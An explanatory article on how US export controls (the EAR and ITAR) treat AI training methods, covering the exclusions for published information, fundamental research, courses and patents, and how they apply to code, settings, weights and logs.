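# United States export controls and published AI training methods: the exclusions for public information and fundamental research

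## What do United States export rules control?

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send abroad or share with foreigners, mostly to protect national security and serve foreign policy. In the United States they cover knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a government licence to ship a machine, and also to email the drawings or explain over the telephone how to build it. The rules exclude much information, especially information that is already published. This exclusion matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers publish many of their methods for training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Whether an export rule can still apply to such a method depends first on what the rules count as an export and as an item.

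The United States restricts exports of defence articles, dual-use goods and technology, and nuclear materials under several statutes (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). Two sets of regulations matter most for technical know-how. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles, the information needed to make them, and related services. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

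According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information*, the EAR cover purely civilian items, "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses, and some purely military items that do not warrant control under the ITAR. People often describe the EAR as "dual-use" rules, which leaves out the first and last of these groups. If export controls apply at all to AI training know-how with no particular tie to a weapon, the relevant rules are therefore the EAR.

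The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the EAR. Before it, the regulations were based mainly on a 1979 act that lapsed from time to time, and presidents used emergency orders to keep the regulations in force during the lapses. ECRA, as set out in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), directs the President to control exports of items (commodities, software and technology) and a short list of activities by United States persons, such as work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Department must keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them as appropriate. It must also have a process for telling people, individually if necessary, that they need a licence. Congress cautioned in the statute's policy section that controls are generally less effective when the United States alone applies them to items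 widely available from foreign sources.

### Exports without a shipment

ECRA defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its text of August 2026, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

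A researcher in Seattle who emails unpublished training code to a colleague in Toronto has made an export, and so has one who dictates the settings of a training run to that colleague over the telephone. Neither export necessarily requires a licence. Under the regulations, whether an export took place is a separate question from whether it required a licence, and the second is harder to answer.

Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a stated standard protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a United States arms embargo. Under these conditions, a laboratory can keep an encrypted backup on a foreign server without exporting the contents. However, anyone who hands over the password knowing that this will release the contents needs the same authorisation as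 for sending the contents themselves.

### Technology and technical data

In the EAR, technology is information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it. Entries on the control list can add other activities. The information can take any form, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* gives examples that include blueprints, formulae, tables, models, manuals and spoken communication. Under the same definitions, modifying an item's design creates a new item, so technology for the improved version counts separately from technology for the original.

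The word "necessary" limits the definition of technology. A press release announcing that a company has trained a better coding agent is information about an item, but it falls outside the definition because nobody needs it to build one. Information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, apart from the separate rules on foreign boycotts, so an exporter who holds only such information does not need an exclusion.

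The ITAR use a different term, technical data. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines it in *Technical data* as information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair, testing or modification of defence articles, along with a few related activities. The term also covers software directly related to defence articles, certain classified information, and information under an invention secrecy order. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A reward function written to train a particular missile's guidance system would easily meet this definition, while a paper on reinforcement learning in general would be unlikely to.

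Both definitions depend on the content of the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile schematic is therefore controlled whether an engineer drew it or a language model generated it. By the same reasoning, a training method that an AI system worked out on its own is subject to the same test as any other information, which is whether it is necessary for an item, and which item.

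### The order of questions

An exporter who wants to know whether a licence is necessary works through a sequence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lays out. Stripped of its side branches, it runs as follows:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR at all?
2. What is its classification on the Commerce Control List?
3. Which country is it going to?
4. Who will receive it?
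5. What will the recipient do with it?

An exporter first determines whether another agency has exclusive control of the item, as the State Department has of defence articles. If so, the exporter follows that agency's rules. If not, the item can be subject to the EAR on three main bases.

The simplest basis for control is location. Everything in the United States, including goods that are only passing through, is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The second basis is origin. An item of United States origin remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so an American company's unpublished source code is still covered when it is stored on a server in Singapore. The EAR also cover foreign technology that has been mixed with controlled American technology if the American share exceeds 25 per cent of the total value, or 10 per cent for a few countries under the heaviest restrictions.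 For some sensitive technology, any American share is enough.

The foreign direct product rules are the third basis, and the furthest-reaching. They apply to items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Each rule has its own conditions. The national security rule, for instance, covers a foreign item that is the direct product of United States-origin technology or software for which BIS requires a written assurance, is itself under national security controls, and is going to one of a specified group of countries. Other rules depend on the buyer. An American idea brings a foreign product under the EAR only if the idea is technology of a kind that one of these rules names and the product meets that rule's other conditions.

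An item's place on the Commerce Control List matters only if the item is subject to the EAR. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its first character is a digit for one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers and 6 for sensors. Its second is a letter for one of five groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. A sensor might fall under 6A002, and the technology for making it under 6E002. Equipment and technology have separate entries, and a control on one does not automatically apply to the other.

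Each ECCN also lists BIS's reasons for controlling the item, which commonly include national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. A mark in the relevant cell means the export needs a licence unless an exception is available. The same file may therefore go freely to one country and not to another. The recipient's nationality can matter as well as the location. In an example from Just Security, passing a piece of controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, passing it to a South African in the United States may raise a deemed-export problem, and the rules may forbid passing it to a Russian in Russia.

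Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the list fall into a residual class with the code EAR99, which BIS calls a "basket". An ordinary office chair is EAR99, and so is a great deal of unpublished software and know-how. Exporters skip the Country Chart for EAR99 items, and most exports of these items need no licence. However, embargoes, bans on dealing with particular parties and restrictions on certain end uses still apply, as they do to everything subject to the EAR.

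BIS can also require a licence without changing the list. It may send a company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a specified transaction now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that ordinarily precede a new regulation, and that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that relies on an EAR99 classification therefore has no guarantee that it will last.

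### Exclusions and licence exceptions

The first question, whether the item or activity is subject to the EAR, matters most. If neither is, BIS says the exporter has no obligations under the EAR, so the ECCN, destination and recipient no longer matter.

The EAR exclude several kinds of information and software, including what is published, what results from fundamental research, what a university teaches in a catalogue course, and what appears in a patent. These exclusions override all three bases of jurisdiction, so a document written by an American and stored on a computer in California can still fall outside the EAR.

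A licence exception is much weaker than an exclusion from the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines it as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that remain subject to the EAR and would otherwise require a licence. Anyone who uses an exception certifies that the conditions are met and must keep records. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and may stop a shipment already on its way. Some prohibitions, including the ban on dealing in breach of a denial order, allow no exceptions. A laboratory that shares a file under a licence exception therefore relies on permission that the government can withdraw, whereas sharing a file outside the EAR requires no permission from BIS.

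BIS tells United States persons who export publicly available technology to also check the ban on supporting the proliferation of certain weapons. That ban governs the person's conduct, so it can apply even when the information itself is excluded from control.

BIS can also change the present exclusions, because they are regulations and an agency can amend its regulations. BIS describes its rules on scope as stating how far it has exercised its legal authority, and expressly not as defining how far that authority extends. ECRA sets an outer limit by forbidding Commerce to control exports that an older emergency-powers statute protects, but an exporter cannot tell from the EAR how far the current rules are from that limit.

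### The parts of a training recipe

For export purposes, what people in AI call a "training recipe" is several things, which do not all fit the same legal category. Agents learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The table lists what a developer needs to repeat this process, with the EAR category that seems to fit each item best before any exclusion is applied.

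| Part | What it contains | Likely category in the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A description of the method, with equations and results | Technology, so far as the information is necessary to develop a model |
| Source code | Human-readable programs that run the training | Software |
| Settings | Numerical choices, such as how fast the model learns and how many attempts it makes per task | Technology |
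| Environments and reward code | Simulated workplaces in which the agent practises, and programs that score it | Mostly software; the task descriptions may be technology |
| Logs | Records of training runs, including failed ones | Technology, where they show how to make a run work |
| Weights | The numbers that the model has learned | Technology, on the prevailing view |
| Expert advice | Explanation and troubleshooting by people who have done it | Technology, where the advice conveys it |

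A paper may describe an algorithm completely but leave out the settings, or give the settings but leave out the environments. Publishing one part does not publish the rest, so each part needs its own answer to the first question.

Sharing source code can be a deemed export, but sharing object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, cannot. For example, an employer could give a foreign employee in Texas a compiled training environment without making a deemed export, but sending the same file to the employee's home country would be an ordinary export.

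Weights are an odd case because they are neither a program nor a description of how to do anything. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control because he considers them the technology item itself, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. BIS also treated weights as technology in January 2025, when it drafted a short-lived entry for certain weights and placed it in group E. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from an Anthropic model, adds that weights and architecture together make up the whole functioning model, and concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. Weights are still distinct from the method used to produce them, and a developer can release either one while keeping the other secret.

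Expert advice is harder to classify because it may leave no file behind. An engineer who tells a foreign laboratory why its training runs keep collapsing may convey technology in conversation, and the EAR apply to that as they would to an email. If the engineer conveys no technology subject to the EAR, there is no export of an item, and BIS has to rely on its narrower powers over the activities of persons. Within their own field, the ITAR let the State Department regulate the help as well as the information. Their definition of "defence service", as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes military training of foreign forces and expressly covers informal instruction and military advice.

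## When does published information fall outside the rules?

Publishing technology or software usually takes it out of the EAR. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in its text of August 2026, defines unclassified technology or software as "published" when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

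"Unclassified" refers only to government secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of official questions and answers, explains that the term means not classified under the executive order on national security information. A company that stamps "confidential" on a training manual has not classified it in this sense, but the manual will probably still fail the test because the company does not let its staff pass it on.

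Under the export rules, neither copyright nor ownership of the physical copy counts as a restriction on dissemination. A journal article can be "published" even though its readers have no right to reprint it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* applies the same principle to software, which can be copyrighted and still be public for export purposes.

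### Routes to publication

Section 734.7 lists five ways to make information public. The words "such as" introduce the list, so the five ways are examples, and another could also meet the general test.

The first is a subscription that any individual can obtain or buy. Information can qualify even if it is sold. An older version of the section, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, capped the price at the cost of reproduction and distribution. The present text has no cap, but BIS said its 2016 rewrite of the definition simplified the structure and kept the same scope, which leaves some doubt about whether expensive material sold outside an ordinary subscription qualifies.

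Information also counts as published if it is in a library or other public collection from which the public can obtain documents. In its official answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a doctoral thesis on controlled technology. The thesis was never generally distributed but is available somewhere at the author's old university. If it is not readily available in the university library, it is not published, and sending a copy to a colleague overseas may require a licence unless the work qualifies as fundamental research.

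Information presented at a conference, seminar or trade show counts as published if the event is open. BIS considers an event open when all technically qualified members of the public may attend and take notes. The organisers can limit numbers, select attendees by scientific competence, ban recordings and charge a fee reasonably related to the cost of the event. The country does not matter, so a talk on reward design at an open conference in Vienna has the same status as one in Boston. A private workshop where a company explains its training methods to selected customers would not qualify.

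Posting information on a website open to the public also counts as publishing it. The regulation sets no minimum number of readers or time online, and it does not require a journal. This is probably the most important route for AI, since a developer can post a paper, a code repository and a set of training environments on the same day.

### Who may see a draft

The fifth route covers material that is not yet public. An author may submit a manuscript, presentation, computer-readable dataset, formula, image, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" if the author intends it to become publicly available once accepted. The author may send it to:

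- co-authors, and editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications, whether domestic or foreign;
- researchers conducting fundamental research;
- organisers of open conferences and other open gatherings.

An American researcher can send an unpublished algorithm to a co-author in another country without a licence if they intend to publish it. In 2016, BIS added researchers doing fundamental research to the list of permitted recipients. The current list of covered materials does not name source code, but a program that implements a training method seems to be a representation of knowledge in the same way as an algorithm.

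This provision depends on the author's intention at the time of submission. Acceptance is not a condition, so if the journal rejects the paper, the earlier submission does not become an unlawful export. If the authors then decide to keep the method as a trade secret, the provision would not cover later copies, because they would no longer be sent with the intention to publish. Nor does it cover any part of the work that the authors never meant to release. For example, a draft that describes a reinforcement learning method can go to a foreign reviewer under this provision, but a private file of tuned settings attached to help the reviewer reproduce the results cannot, unless the authors plan to publish the settings too.

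Investors, customers and prospective business partners are not among the listed recipients. An author who shows them a draft needs another basis for doing so, such as the fundamental research exclusion or the absence of a licence requirement for that item and destination.

### Publishing needs no licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not require anyone to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before publishing. In its official answers to questions, BIS considers a scientist who wants to send a paper to a publisher abroad, on a subject for which exports to every country except Canada need a licence. BIS says the scientist needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology that is already published or that the transaction itself makes public. This applies wherever the author works, including at a company laboratory or a university. BIS also states that the EAR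 "do not restrict your ability to publish information".

The owner of controlled information can end the control by publishing it. The preamble to the 2016 final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, records objections to this from several people. One called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the post might not stay up for long. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that technology or software published under section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR. A company can therefore post an unpublished training method without notifying the government, even if sending the same file privately to a foreign laboratory would have required a licence.

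Even when the EAR do not restrict publication, a nondisclosure agreement may forbid it, and a government grant or contract may require a review first. According to the official answers, the EAR do not stop an author from exporting a conference paper that breaches an agreement with a federal sponsor. The author may still face penalties under the contract or other laws.

### Paywalls, gates, licences and leaks

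A paper behind a journal's paywall is published if anyone can buy access. Gated repositories are harder to classify because some require only an account, while others require an application that the owner can refuse. Neither the regulation nor the 2016 answers cover them directly, but BIS's treatment of libraries and factory tours offers some guidance. BIS accepts that a library can be open to the public even if it controls entry to prevent theft or protect its users. It also accepts that technology revealed on a factory tour may count as published if the tour is truly open to all members of the public, including competitors, and any fee is reasonably related to the tour's cost.

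By analogy, information in a repository probably falls outside the rules if everyone who registers gets access and may share what they download. It probably does not if the owner turns away competitors or makes users promise to keep the contents to themselves. The answer is less clear if the owner approves applicants according to their research experience. BIS allows conference organisers to select people in this way, but it has not extended that permission to online collections, and a cautious exporter would not assume that it applies.

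The test concerns restrictions on dissemination, but many licences restrict use. A licence that lets anyone copy and share a training environment but forbids commercial use would seem to pass. The rules on encryption support this reading. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, source code can be publicly available even if its users have agreed to pay a fee or royalty for selling products developed with it. By contrast, a contract that forbids recipients to pass the code on restricts dissemination itself. The least certain case is a licence that allows sharing only with people who accept the same terms, because this condition applies to further dissemination, though it may be slight in practice.

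The status of leaked material is also unsettled. Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the information available. During the 2016 revision, a commenter said the definition did not seem to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, but replied only that other laws and regulations address such cases. On a literal reading, a stolen training recipe becomes "published" once it is on a public website, so someone who downloads it and sends it abroad has not exported anything subject to the EAR. In its guidance, the University of Nevada, Reno takes the narrower view that only a person who is free to publish information can make it publicly available.

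The thief is more legally exposed than someone who later reads the stolen material. BIS explains in the same preamble that someone who breaks into a database and transfers technology to himself or another person has caused its release, and needs authorisation whenever an export to that person would require it. An intruder who passes a company's unpublished code to a foreign buyer may therefore have violated the EAR before posting anything, and publishing the code later would not undo the transfer.

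### Courses and patents

Section 734.3(b)(3), as reproduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security, contains several smaller exclusions. One covers information and software released by instruction in a catalogue course, or its associated teaching laboratory, at an academic institution. Under the official answers, it covers a graduate course on designing very fast integrated circuits that foreign students attend. The professor needs no licence even if some students come from countries to which such exports generally require one, and even if the lectures include unpublished results from the professor's own laboratory. The same applies to a course at a foreign university.

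In 2015, BIS proposed rewording the exclusion for information taught in courses, using the ITAR's language about "general" principles "commonly taught in schools". Twenty-seven commenters objected that the change could make courses with advanced or novel content subject to the EAR. BIS agreed that it could, although it had not intended this, and went back to the old wording.

A university course on training agents would therefore fall outside the EAR, including a laboratory session in which students run the instructor's unpublished code. A company's paid course would most likely not, because the company is not an academic institution. It might qualify as an open seminar instead, if all interested and technically qualified people can attend and the fee reflects the cost of the event rather than of producing the information. The academic exclusion covers only what instructors release by teaching,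 so a professor who later emails the same unpublished code to a foreign company needs another basis for sending it.

The patent exclusion covers information that appears in a patent or an open patent application at any patent office in the world, unless an invention secrecy order applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "impossible to impose export controls that would restrict access" to this information, because anyone can obtain it from the public record and spread it further. The exclusion covers only what the patent or application discloses. If a company patents a method for scoring an agent's attempts, its unpublished records of failed training runs remain subject to the EAR.

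### Public domain under the ITAR

The ITAR have a similar but narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.11 Public domain* (2016) gives the definition under its former number. Information must be published and generally accessible through one of a fixed list of channels, such as newsstands, bookstores, libraries, patents and periodicals with second-class mailing privileges. Conferences count only if they take place in the United States. The list has no separate entry for websites, but it includes public release in any form. NASA's *ITAR Definitions* reproduces this clause, which applies only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

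| | EAR: "published" | ITAR: "public domain" |
|---|---|---|
| Listed channels | Examples of a general test | A fixed list |
| Open conference abroad | Counts | Not on the list |
| Posting on a public website | Counts without approval | Needs approval, in the government's view |

Sources disagree about whether the last difference is as sharp as the government believes. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists websites without access controls among the places where already published information may be found. The Export Law Blog, written by a critic of the State Department's approach, reports that the department had previously refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain. In the preamble to a 2020 firearms rule, BIS said the ITAR treats unrestricted posting of technical data where foreigners can reach it as an export that requires authorisation.

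The State Department tried to make this requirement explicit in June 2015. Its proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), included a general test for the public domain much like the one in the EAR, with public websites among the examples. Technical data would not be in the public domain, however, if someone had made them public without authorisation. That authorisation could come from the State Department's own defence trade office, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, the relevant government contracting entity or another official with the necessary authority. The State Department said these requirements were "not new" and only stated an existing duty more clearly. Results of fundamental research, principles commonly taught in schools and information in patents would have needed no approval.

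The proposal would also have made it an ITAR violation to pass on technical data while knowing that its first release was unauthorised. Copying the data without that knowledge would have been lawful until the government told the person that the release was unauthorised. For example, a blogger who reposted a missile drawing in good faith would have had to stop once notified, even if hundreds of other sites still hosted it. Publication would therefore not have ended control under the proposal, whereas it normally does under the EAR.

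The State Department did not adopt this text. BIS alone received thirty comments opposing a provision in the State Department's definition, evidently the authorisation requirement, that had no counterpart in the EAR. It set them aside because they concerned the other agency's rules. In 2016 the State Department completed its new definitions of export and release but left the remaining ones to separate rulemakings. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) later reorganised the ITAR's definitions part. The definition of public domain is now in section 120.34, and CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, checked in February 2026, still has the old list of channels.

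The ban on knowingly passing on unauthorised material therefore never became part of the regulations. The department already held that a first release needs approval before it proposed the ban, and it did not drop that view when the ban was not adopted. This matters for a training method only if the method is technical data for a defence article, as a reward function for a missile's guidance system would be.

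### Encryption software

Encryption software in list entry 5D002 remains subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets further conditions, which differ for source code and object code.

The conditions for publicly available source code are now light. If the code uses standard cryptography, it is not subject to the EAR. If it uses "non-standard cryptography", the publisher must email BIS and a second government address the code's internet location or a copy of the code. A publisher who gave the location must write again only if the location changes, while one who sent a copy must send another whenever the cryptographic functions change. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source developers, presents this as a two-part test in which the code must be public and must either use standard cryptography or have a notification on file. Publicly available object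 code is also outside the EAR when its source code meets these conditions.

The rules for encryption software used to be stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the exclusion for publicly available software did not cover controlled encryption software. Even then, a printed book containing encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, while the same code on a disk was. The current regulations still distinguish between print and electronic form, but electronic source code is no longer subject to the EAR if it meets the conditions on public availability and notification.

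The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", and not for any informational or theoretical value. That aim fits the distinction between printed and electronic code better than secrecy would, since a reader can type the code in from the book. The wording of section 734.7 is also consistent with that aim, because the exception covers only encryption software. Encryption technology, listed separately as 5E002, is no longer subject to the EAR once published, like other technology. A researcher who publishes a paper on a new cipher need not notify BIS about the paper, but may have to email it about the accompanying program.

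### Files for making guns

The second exception is more recent, and it shows how BIS can narrow the exclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) has only the encryption exception in section 734.7. In May of that year, the State and Commerce Departments proposed to move many non-automatic firearms from the ITAR to the EAR. The government's view was that the ITAR required authorisation to post a file for printing a gun, but after the move, posting the file would have made it "published" and ended the control.

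Many commenters objected that anyone abroad could then download a file and make an untraceable weapon. Others replied that books, magazines, videos and websites already described gun-making in such detail that control would be impractical, and some cited the constitutional right to free speech. Lawsuits over gun files were already under way. In its final rule, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security said its general criteria for published information did not need to change, but it made an exception for one type of file.

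The exception is narrow. A file remains subject to the EAR only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, in one of four list entries.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, such as G-code, the instructions that direct a machine tool.
- It is ready for insertion into a machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment that uses it to produce the item.

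An article explaining how a receiver works meets none of the last conditions, and BIS stated that people remained free to communicate ideas about the software and technology. BIS also did not seek to control books or magazines like those in a public library, or the transfer of the files by hand or mail between Americans inside the country. It said it treated online distribution of the files differently because they can cause a machine to turn physical material into a gun and are easy to share online without being traced. A court injunction delayed the change for these files until 26 May 2021, after which licence requests for them came under the Commerce Department's rules, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

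In less than two years, BIS went from a proposal that would have left published gun files uncontrolled to a final rule that controlled them. It did not need a new statute for this exception. To support the rule, BIS cited language in ECRA, passed in the meantime, that calls for a system flexible enough to address new threats. The agency also acknowledged a limit in ECRA, which requires controls to focus on core technologies and other items that could pose a serious national security threat.

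If BIS applied the same reasoning to a training recipe, a new exception would be least likely to cover the paper. Source code, environments and reward programs are functional because a computer can run them, and model weights are functional once someone loads them into the right software. But a gun file is close to a complete set of instructions for a machine that needs only material. Using a repository of training code also requires a model to start from, a lot of computing power and usually people who can tell why a run has failed. BIS would have to explain why it should treat the two kinds of file the same way. The August 2026 text of section 734.7 contains no exception for AI training code, environments or weights.

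## What does the fundamental research exclusion cover?

Researchers often want to share a training method with foreign colleagues long before they have a paper ready. During this period, a separate exclusion takes technology and software outside the EAR if they come from fundamental research and the researchers are free to publish them. The exclusion grew out of a Cold War policy for universities, but its current wording can also cover companies.

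### The 1985 directive

In the 1970s and early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American technology to strengthen their militaries. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial from the American Institute of Physics, traces the debate over restraints on scientific communication to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. A 1985 White House statement held by the Reagan Library describes widespread concern that such restraints would also stop scientists from exchanging basic findings.

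In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer. The Reagan administration cited this finding in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

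Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the government controls it through classification. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, so researchers usually know from the start whether their work is secret. The agency must also review its awards periodically.

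The policy rules out other restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This exception is significant because export controls rest on such statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the then-new directive, welcomed its opening assertion but pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that could let the administration reassert control.

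NSDD-189 is still in force, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's review of recent policy, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). The Defense Department has reaffirmed it in a memorandum to the military departments, which the Association of American Universities reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. However, the directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. An AI company that pays for its own research has to rely on the export regulations themselves.

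### What section 734.8 excludes

The EAR provision is section 734.8, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Under its current text, the technology or software must arise during or result from fundamental research, and the researchers must intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers "ordinarily" publish and share widely with their peers. The team must also have accepted no restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons.

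Under the exclusion, researchers are considered to intend to publish their results to the extent that they are free to publish them without restriction. For example, a university group studying reinforcement learning may have thousands of training logs, too many to fit in a paper. If the group is free to post the logs, the exclusion seems to cover them even if the group never posts them. It would not cover them if the group had promised a sponsor to keep them confidential.

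Research does not have to be theoretical to meet the EAR definition. NSDD-189 contrasted fundamental research with industrial development, design and production, but the EAR definition omits this contrast. Work on a practical training technique can therefore qualify if researchers ordinarily publish results of that kind. It is less clear how "ordinarily" applies to training agents, since some developers publish their recipes and others keep them secret. A laboratory's own record of publishing would presumably help its case.

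Universities must now meet the same definition of fundamental research as anyone else. Under the older text that COGR reproduces, research by a university's scientists, engineers or students would "normally" count as fundamental. The current section has no such presumption.

This exclusion is broader than the rule for sending drafts to reviewers and co-authors because researchers can rely on it before they have a manuscript. They can discuss an unfinished result and share the code behind it. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR generally permit such collaboration, even with nationals of countries of concern.

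### Reviews before publication

Sponsors and employers often want to review results before publication. Whether the exclusion still applies depends on the purpose of the review and on who can block publication.

| Review or restriction | Effect under section 734.8 |
|---|---|
| A check that publication will not compromise patent rights, with only a temporary delay | The exclusion still applies |
| A sponsor's check solely for proprietary information that it gave the researchers | The exclusion still applies |
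| A federal agency's or federally funded research centre's own system for reviewing its scientists' work | The exclusion still applies |
| Voluntary review by the United States government | The exclusion applies if the researchers release the work in line with the review and any resulting controls |
| A sponsor's right to block publication for other reasons | The exclusion does not apply while the restriction lasts |
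| A government right to refuse permission to publish, or a limit on foreign participation | The exclusion applies only if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish |

Industry sponsorship often complicates use of the exclusion. According to Florida International University's guidance, *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, research does not qualify if the sponsor imposes a general requirement to hold publication "pending review", if the review lasts longer than the sponsor reasonably needs to remove its proprietary data, or if a clause lets the sponsor choose researchers by nationality.

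Suppose a chip company funds a university project on training agents and supplies unpublished details of its hardware. The company can check the draft paper for those details without affecting the exclusion. If it can also make the team delete the training settings because a competitor might use them, the team is no longer free to publish them.

Standard government wording is less of a problem because a grant can remind researchers of the export laws, or of the government's right to classify their work, without imposing a specific national security control. Restricted results qualify for the exclusion once every restriction on publication has expired or the sponsor has removed it.

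The provision on voluntary review could matter for research on dangerous AI capabilities. A developer can show a paper to a federal agency before posting it and still rely on the exclusion, provided the developer follows any controls that result from the review.

### Results and inputs

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not technology or software that researchers receive to do the work. It also does not cover equipment, because section 734.8 applies only to technology and software. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to ship a controlled instrument even if it can send its results anywhere.

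The same division applies to AI. Suppose a company lends a university the unpublished source code for a simulated office in which agents practise. The university team writes a better reward function and is free to publish it, so the reward function falls outside the EAR. The company's code remains subject to the EAR, and the university must consider separately whether it can show the code to a foreign student. The answer would probably change if the company also planned to publish the code, because the rule on sending drafts to researchers would then apply.

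Model weights can be either a result or an input. If a team trains a model from scratch and is free to release the weights, the exclusion seems to cover them, on the prevailing view that weights are technology. Weights that a company supplies as a starting point are an input. Fine-tuned weights, which a team produces by training an existing model further, are harder to classify because they are a result that retains much of the input. Section 734.8 has no specific rule for them. In practice, the answer would probably depend on the contract, since a company that lends secret weights is unlikely to let the team publish a slightly altered copy.

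### Deciding midway not to publish

Under a note to section 734.8, a researcher, institution or company that planned to publish its research may later decide to restrict the results or keep them proprietary. The technology or software then becomes subject to the EAR if it meets one of the usual bases of jurisdiction, such as being in the United States.

For example, an AI company in California might employ an engineer on a work visa and collaborate with a researcher in Zurich. From January to April, the team is free to publish everything and shares its results with both people. In May, the company decides to keep the reward code secret. Emailing the unpublished code to Zurich is now an export of an item subject to the EAR, and showing it to the engineer is a deemed export. Either may need a licence.

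The note applies from the time of the decision, so it does not make the earlier sharing unlawful. It also does not require anyone to recall copies, and it does not explain how to treat what the engineer and the Zurich researcher already know. A company that keeps no record of when it made the decision may have trouble showing which exports came before it.

A company can also decide to withhold only part of the work. If it publishes the algorithm but withholds the settings, only the settings lose the exclusion. Anything the team has already published stays published. The choice of what to withhold therefore matters more than the project's label, especially for a training recipe with many separable parts.

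### Can a company laboratory qualify?

Section 734.8 does not limit the exclusion to universities. Its note on changed plans expressly mentions companies, which would make little sense if their research could never qualify. *Resources for SRAs*, the University of South Florida's guide to export rules, also says the EAR allows fundamental research outside universities.

An AI company's laboratory can therefore qualify, but many of its projects probably do not. Employees commonly need permission to publish, and the company may refuse to protect a commercial lead, which is not one of the purposes for which the exclusion permits review. The rule for sponsors is of limited help because it lets a sponsor protect only the information it gave the researchers, not what they discovered.

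Suppose teams at two companies develop the same method for training coding agents. One company has agreed in writing that its team may publish the method, code and settings after a short patent check. The team's unpublished results are outside the EAR, so a team member can send them to a colleague in Seoul without a licence. At the other company, a committee decides at the end of each project whether publication would help competitors. Its researchers are not free to publish, even if the committee approves most papers, so their results are subject to the EAR until the committee approves release.

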